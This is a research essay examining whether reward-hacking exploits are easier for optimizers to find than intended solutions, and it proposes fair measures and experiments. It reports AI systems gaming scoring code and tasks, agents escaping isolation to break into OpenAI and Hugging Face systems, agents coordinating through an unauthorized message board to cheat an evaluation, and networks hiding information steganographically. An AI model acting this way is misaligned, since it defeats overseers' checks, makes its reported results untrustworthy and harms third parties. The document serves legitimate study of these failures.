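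The difference in difficulty also shrinks as skill improves. At $p = 0.9$, the exploit takes only about twice as many attempts as the intended solution. For a very capable optimizer, a modest difference in reward can therefore matter more than a large difference in the number of steps. When the exploit is the shorter behavior, the same arithmetic makes a strong optimizer less likely than a weak one to miss the intended solution.

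Wong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more exploitation on harder programming problems, and the relative rewards may explain why. In their experiment, an exploit earned no more than a correct solution, so a model that solved most problems had little to gain from cheating. In the traffic experiment, stopping the cars scored higher than merging them well, so a model that got better at merging could still score higher by stopping them. More skill should reduce exploitation when the intended solution can earn the full reward, and increase it when only an exploit can.

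### What later work says about capability

Later authors have adopted the view that exploits grow with capability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Pan and colleagues on policies that become better at reward hacking.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar order of events, in which high scores go with genuine quality early in training but the two diverge as optimization continues. Dharna and colleagues write that the capabilities of large modern models can "supercharge" older kinds of failure.

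A discussion paper, a survey and a collection of anecdotes are not an independent test. The figures for finished language models are mixed. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, exploited fewer impossible programming tasks than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But a developer can train a newer model to avoid exploits as well as to be more capable, so this result doesn't refute Pan and colleagues. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to change a model's size or training time while keeping the rest of its training the same, as Pan and colleagues did with their much smaller networks.

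### Hundreds of agents and one evaluation

In July 2026, a group of language-model agents took a complicated route to a score. OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity problems, with reduced safeguards and each agent in its own isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal research model was mainly responsible.

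*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three researchers learned during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary post of the same title, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board over a week. Within four hours, they had a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept such cheats.

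InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated on goals that none could have achieved alone. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) adds that they divided up the work of studying the evaluation, which came to include the attack on Hugging Face. One agent apparently agreed to an experiment that would make its own attempt fail.

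The four hours fit the claim that exploits are easy to reach, but the days of joint work don't. Once the agents had a cheat, they still had to get past the scoring system, which took more coordination than any other exploit described so far. According to Mother Jones, some of the test problems were impossible, so the agents could not have solved those honestly. For the others, whether cheating was easier depends on how often the same models could solve the problems honestly.

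The message board probably made the exploit much easier to reach than its complexity suggests. Agents that share their results can build on each other's work instead of each having to complete every step alone, much as keeping each right choice shortened the search in the ten-step example. The agents also reasoned about what to try next, so the formula for random guessing would greatly overestimate how long they needed.

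This evaluation shows what trained models did, not how training first produced such behavior. The evidence about individual agents also needs some caution because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records, and they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had misreported something.

### Ease relative to current skill

A defender of the claim can reply that ease depends on what the optimizer can already do. The blinking-platform bug in Q\*bert was out of reach for a random network, but it may have been close for one that regularly finished the first level. Suppose one in a thousand finished levels happens to follow the sequence that triggers the bug. An agent that finishes the level in 1 percent of its games would need about 100,000 games to find the bug. An agent that almost always finishes it would need only about 1,000, which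 might be fewer than it needs to learn the next level.

By the time box surfing appeared, the seekers could already climb ramps and move boxes, and much of what they still had to learn was how to combine these skills. The claim would then be that at each stage of training, the nearest exploit is easier to reach than the next improvement in the intended skill.

This version is more plausible, but it no longer implies that exploits come first. It would still hold if an optimizer spent most of its training learning the intended skill and found an exploit only near the end. A designer who saw only intended behavior in a million attempts therefore could not conclude that the optimizer would never find a loophole.

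The reply also weakens the explanation. The number of right choices and the share of parameter space were supposed to show why exploits are easy, and researchers can estimate both, at least roughly, before training starts. Ease relative to current skill depends on what the optimizer happens to have learned. On the same task, the same exploit could be easier than the intended solution for one optimizer and harder for another, so it would no longer make sense to call the exploit easier in general.

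The claim that an exploit was close also becomes circular if the only evidence for it is that the optimizer found the exploit, because no result could then count against it. In Q\*bert, two of the three runs didn't find the bug within five hours. Saying that the bug was close for the successful network and distant for the others only restates this outcome, unless closeness was measured before the discovery.

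When the intended solution is impossible, the revised claim is true but not very informative, because any exploit that works is easier than something that can't succeed. Seekers had no ordinary way into a fort when every ramp was locked far away, and an agent given an impossible test problem can't solve it honestly.

The stopped cars are a problem even for the revised claim. Small networks could surely learn to brake, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why they kept merging. If networks had to pass through lower reward to get from merging to stopping, then stopping was harder to reach than its simplicity suggests. That would explain why the smaller networks didn't learn to stop, but the larger networks would have kept stopping because it scored higher.

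## Loopholes that were missed and how to measure ease fairly

Measuring how often exploits come before intended solutions would require counting all the runs in which either could have appeared. The published cases are a small part of those runs, and researchers published most of them because an exploit appeared.

### How the collections picked their cases

In 2018, Lehman and colleagues published what they call a "greatest hits" collection, choosing 32 of the 90 stories they received after asking on the mailing lists of digital evolution researchers. Only two of its four categories concern flawed scores and software bugs. The other two cover solutions better than anyone expected and solutions that resemble those in nature.

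Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes for the 2026 sequel. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from interviews and publications. Some of the 26 are successes, such as a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

Choosing cases because they are surprising can reverse the true proportions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 experiments, the exploit came first in 100 and the intended solution in 900. If researchers report half of the exploits but only 1 percent of the intended solutions, the published reports will contain 50 exploits and 9 intended solutions. Exploits then make up about 85 percent of the reports, even though they came first in only 10 percent of the experiments.

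The effect on ease is harder to predict. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers often just fix the bugs behind exploits and move on, so the collections may underrepresent the easiest exploits. The collections also leave out the hardest ones, because a loophole that no optimizer finds goes unreported.

### What trained agents missed

We can know that an optimizer missed a loophole only if someone found it another way. Human playtesters and speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, know many loopholes, but hardly any published work checks which of those loopholes trained agents fail to find.

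The best example comes from the game company Electronic Arts. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The agents earned reward for each goal and partial reward for moving the puck closer and taking promising shots. In 20 ordinary training runs with different random seeds, nine agents ended up with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand shot from the right.

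The researchers then trained agents one after another, and an agent earned no reward for a goal if an earlier agent had used the same type of shot within 2 meters of the same place. Ten rounds produced the two familiar strategies and eight more. When the researchers first showed such results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found. The ordinary runs ended with only two strategies, so they must have missed at least four of those six.

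The missed exploits don't seem to have been much harder to learn. Ten rounds, each training a new agent from scratch, took 14 hours, or 84 minutes per agent on average. The ordinary runs took between 16 and 152 minutes. An ordinary run stopped when the agent scored in 90 percent of its attempts or no longer improved, so an agent that had found one good shot gained little by trying others. It may also have scored in other ways earlier in training.

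Twenty runs are also too few to show that a strategy never wins. A strategy that wins in 14 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of not winning in any of the twenty.

Fuchs and colleagues don't reveal which six strategies were exploits, because players could use them. The two common shots may therefore have been exploits or fair ways to score. The study is good evidence that optimizers miss loopholes, but we can't tell from it whether the agents found exploits before fair strategies.

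Speedrunners have documented glitches for decades, but an agent that falls short of their records hasn't necessarily missed a loophole, because a record can also come from precise ordinary play. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents with human records in nine games. No agent matched a record within the budget, and the best average time was more than twice as long.

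One of their experiments shows how a search can miss a much better route. An agent edited a complete list of controller inputs for one level, replayed it, saw how long it took and tried again, normally 200 times. The agents that started from a working but slow run of 9,498 frames all ended within 12 percent of that time. Five of six models finished the level 3.8 to 4.9 times faster when they started with no run, so these five could find a fast route but missed it when they started from the slow one.

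People miss loopholes too. Fujinuma and colleagues mention a glitch in Super Mario Bros. that a speedrunner discovered 40 years after the game's release. In Q\*bert, by contrast, an evolved network found a bug in only hours that the game's original developers didn't know about.

Part of the reason agents find glitches that people missed may be that they have "no prior understanding of how a game is intended to be played", as *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts it. An untrained agent is as likely to try a senseless move as a sensible one. The glitches people have found therefore aren't a fair sample of those an agent could find.

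Agents also seem to need extra help to learn some tricks that people know. According to The Autopian's *How a YouTuber Spent Years Teaching AI How to Beat Him*, an agent for the racing game Trackmania learned to drift with a special in-game trick and "some heavy reinforcement". This suggests the trick was far from what the agent did by itself, although one magazine anecdote is weak evidence.

### Whether exploits are the usual failure

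Irpan (2018) argues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that exploits are much less common than their fame suggests. Drawing on his experience as a reinforcement learning researcher at Google, he writes that "Reward hacking is the exception" and that the usual failure is getting stuck in a poor local optimum.

Irpan's main example is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for its forward speed. In one run, it ended up on its back and pushed itself along. Irpan guesses that it first learned to fall forward, which was better than standing still, and then to turn the fall into a backflip with one strong push, which earned slightly more. From that position, wriggling forward was probably easier to learn than getting up and running.

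In another run, a two-part arm was supposed to reach a target. Its random starting weights mostly produced the strongest possible forces, so the arm spun very fast. To improve, it would have had to try several slowing movements in a row, and it never did.

Failure can be common even when the reward has no obvious loophole. Irpan trained an agent to balance a pendulum in ten separate runs, using a reward that rose smoothly toward the goal, and three of the runs failed. He gives no comparable count of exploits, so his claim about how rare they are is based on experience. He also notes that negative results are hard to write about, which would make poor local optima less likely to appear in the literature than amusing exploits.

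For Irpan, reward hacking implies a clever solution that earns more than the intended one. By that standard, the flipped Lego brick was only a poor local optimum, because it probably earned less than a proper stack. His examples contradict the claim that exploits are the usual result of training, but they support the mechanism behind it. The robot on its back and the spinning arm both settled on the behavior that was easiest to reach from where they were, even though it didn't score very well.

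Irpan doesn't appear to have revised this argument. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that newer methods were better at escaping bad local optima. If so, exploits would make up a larger share of failures without becoming easier to find. For example, if 30 of 100 runs get stuck and 5 end in exploits, exploits account for 14 percent of the failures. If better methods reduce the stuck runs to 5 and the number of exploits stays the same, exploits account for half.

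Practitioners who train language models describe the opposite of Irpan's experience. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* reports that reward hacking "seems to be the rule" in reinforcement learning on these models. The problem appeared in practically the first experiment, which trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes reward hacking as increasingly evident in early and mid-2025. It relies on METR for this, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

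*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* quotes METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to exploit the scoring in 1 to 2 percent of its attempts at two sets of tasks. A behavior could be "the rule" in the sense that it appears in almost every training run, and still be that rare in the finished model.

Unusually, the same post also generalizes about timing, describing the exploits of older systems as accidents that were "usually either simple or took a long time for the model to learn". The ones that took a long time don't fit the idea that exploits come early. The post lists as open questions how often models exploit tasks they could have solved, and how often they do so immediately rather than after honest attempts have failed. Answers to both would be better evidence about ease than further examples.

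### Why a discovered exploit looks easy

Calling an exploit easy because an optimizer found it is circular, as a second-hand story in Irpan's post illustrates. A friend of his was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, and nothing held the table down. The arm knocked the table over, and the target happened to land next to the end of the arm.

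Whichever solution the arm had found, we could have explained afterwards why it was easier. We can say that slamming was easier because it takes one violent movement and no precision. If the arm had learned to reach the point normally, we could have said just as confidently that reaching was easier, because a smooth movement takes the arm there and slamming works only if the table falls the right way. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes surprising results look predictable, and it probably makes exploits look easier to find, too.

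There is also a statistical reason not to judge an exploit by its discovery. Imagine a simulator with 1,000 separate loopholes, each of which a training run has a one in a thousand chance of finding. The chance that a run finds at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

Suppose a task has 1,000 possible exploits, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of being found in a run, and an intended solution with a 10 percent chance. About 63 percent of runs will find at least one exploit, roughly six times as many as find the intended solution, even though each exploit is a hundred times less likely to be found. In that case, finding some exploit is easy, but finding the particular one in the anecdote was not. The designer would also need a different remedy, because closing the loophole that the optimizer found would leave 999 others.

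### A photograph hidden inside a map

Human intuition about what is complicated can be just as misleading. CycleGAN is a method for converting pictures from one type to another. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and a second turned maps into photographs. The score rewarded both realistic results and the second network's recovery of the original photograph from the map. The designers hoped this would force the map to represent the photograph's contents properly.

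The recovered photographs were suspiciously good. In one, black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although that part of the map looked solid gray. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, they found a fine pattern in the seemingly empty areas of the map.

To find out where the information was, they added random noise to the maps and measured how much the recovered photographs changed, averaged over 50 photographs. Noise of about 1 percent of the brightness range, too faint to see, had nearly the maximum effect. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the recovered photograph. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little damage, so most of the information was in tiny differences between nearby pixels, not in the visible map.

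Gradient descent can learn to hide a photograph in a map through small improvements, without the plan a person would need. For example, suppose a map has 256 by 256 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, and a network adds up the pixels with a weight of +1 or −1 each. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, the sum changes by about 655. Switching 100 pixels from black to white, which would be plainly visible, changes it by at most 100. The invisible change is the stronger signal, and every pixel contributes to it from the start. A real map has to carry many details at once, so each detail gets a much weaker signal, which may be why a little noise erased them.

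Each network also made the other's task easier. Chu and colleagues could make the second network produce any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map, and the pattern needed became fainter as training went on. This fits a gradual process in which one network encodes a slightly clearer signal and the other becomes slightly better at decoding it.

Even so, this case can't show that the exploit won because it was easy. A map omits details such as roof colors, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. Without hidden information, a map can't carry enough to recover the photograph perfectly, so hiding the information scored higher than any honest solution could. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map, which could carry the extra information openly. If the trained model still hid it in the visible part, higher reward would be a much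 less convincing explanation for the exploit.

### Four measures that don't depend on the outcome

An estimate of ease is not circular if researchers can make it before they know what training will produce. They can do this in at least four ways, which can give very different estimates.

Suppose a grader gives full marks to any correct program and also to any response containing one particular string of 12 random letters. The model being trained solves 20 percent of the problems, and nothing in the prompt reveals the string. The table compares writing a correct program with producing the string. It uses random typing to represent random search and assumes that a correct program is 200 letters long.

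| Measure | Secret string | Correct program | Which looks easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery time under random search | About $10^{17}$ attempts | About $10^{283}$ attempts | Secret string |
| Frequency before training | Practically never | 1 response in 5 | Correct program |
| Length of the shortest program | About 56 bits, plus a command to print it | Much longer for a method that solves every problem | Secret string |
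| Reasoning needed before the reward is secured | None | A good deal | Secret string |

Three of the four measures favor the exploit, but training would almost certainly find correct programs and never find the string. In this example, frequency before training is the best guide of the four for a language model.

*Discovery time under random search* suits blind searches, but it doesn't account for partial reward or what the optimizer has already learned. It also fails for CycleGAN, because two networks with random weights would almost never share a code for hiding photographs, yet gradient descent reliably produces one.

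*Frequency before training* reflects the model's existing habits, and researchers can estimate it by sampling. But they have to know which exploit to look for, and they can easily miss rare ones. If an exploit doesn't appear in 10,000 responses, its true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would appear around 30 times in a training run of 102,400 responses, as in the LeetCode experiments. The measure also doesn't show whether training can reach an exploit gradually. Sims's swimming creatures presumably didn't start out twitching at full speed, and *SimHack* found that starting rates alone don't predict when an exploit takes over.

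Judging a solution's simplicity by the *length of the shortest program* that implements it can correct some human prejudices. A few lines of code can hide one picture in another by overwriting the least important digits of each pixel, so CycleGAN's trick may be simple in this sense. But researchers can only estimate this length, and it depends somewhat on the programming language. A short program, like the secret string, can also be far from anything the optimizer currently does.

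The *reasoning needed before the reward is secured* can help to detect exploits, but it leaves out the search.

A fifth measure takes more training but avoids most of these problems. Researchers could train one set of copies of a model with reward only for the exploit, and another set with reward only for the intended solution. The number of attempts each set needs to learn its behavior would reflect the starting point, the partial rewards and the optimizer. Researchers could then predict which behavior a third set would learn first if either one earned reward. Fuchs and colleagues did something similar when they stopped rewarding shots that earlier agents had found. This method requires someone to identify the exploit beforehand.

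### An experiment with equal payoffs

The simplest decisive experiment would use two combination locks. An agent chooses among five actions at each step. One sequence of $k_I$ right choices reaches the intended goal, and a different sequence of $k_E$ right choices triggers a loophole. Either one earns exactly 1 point and ends the attempt. If the agent acts at random until its first success, the probability that it finds the exploit first is

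$$\frac{0.2^{k_E}}{0.2^{k_E} + 0.2^{k_I}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.2^{\,k_I - k_E}}.$$

The chance that the exploit comes first is 50 percent if the two sequences are equally long, 83 percent if the exploit is one choice shorter, and 17 percent if it is one choice longer. Twenty runs per condition would be enough for a useful test. If the exploit is one choice shorter, it should have about a 90 percent chance of coming first in at least 15 of them. If difficulty made no difference, that chance would be only about 2 percent.

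The locks can test whether difficulty determines the order, but not whether exploits are usually easier, because swapping the labels "exploit" and "intended" would change nothing for the agent.

A version for language models could combine four levels of problem difficulty with four levels of exploit difficulty, including exploits that the model produces less often than correct answers. The exploit might be a phrase that the grader accepts in place of a solution, and a response with both would earn only 1 point. Researchers would measure the difficulty of each behavior separately and publish their predictions before the experiment. With 20 runs for each of the 16 combinations, it would take 320 runs, about as many as *SimHack* reports.

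Honest attempts would often fail, so in half of the runs the grader could accept the phrase only as often as the model currently solves the problems. If the exploit took over just as often in those runs, greater reliability could not explain why it took over. An exploit that works on every problem may also spread faster, so some runs could use one phrase for all problems and others a different phrase for each problem.

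The mechanism would be well supported if optimizers first found whichever solution had separately been measured as easier, whether that was the exploit or the intended one. If they found exploits first even when those had been measured as harder, ease could not explain the order.

To learn how often real exploits are easier, researchers would also need a sample of ordinary tasks that nobody had picked for their surprising results. Playtesters or programmers could list the loopholes in each task before training began. The researchers would then publish every run, including those in which the agent found none of the listed loopholes or learned nothing.
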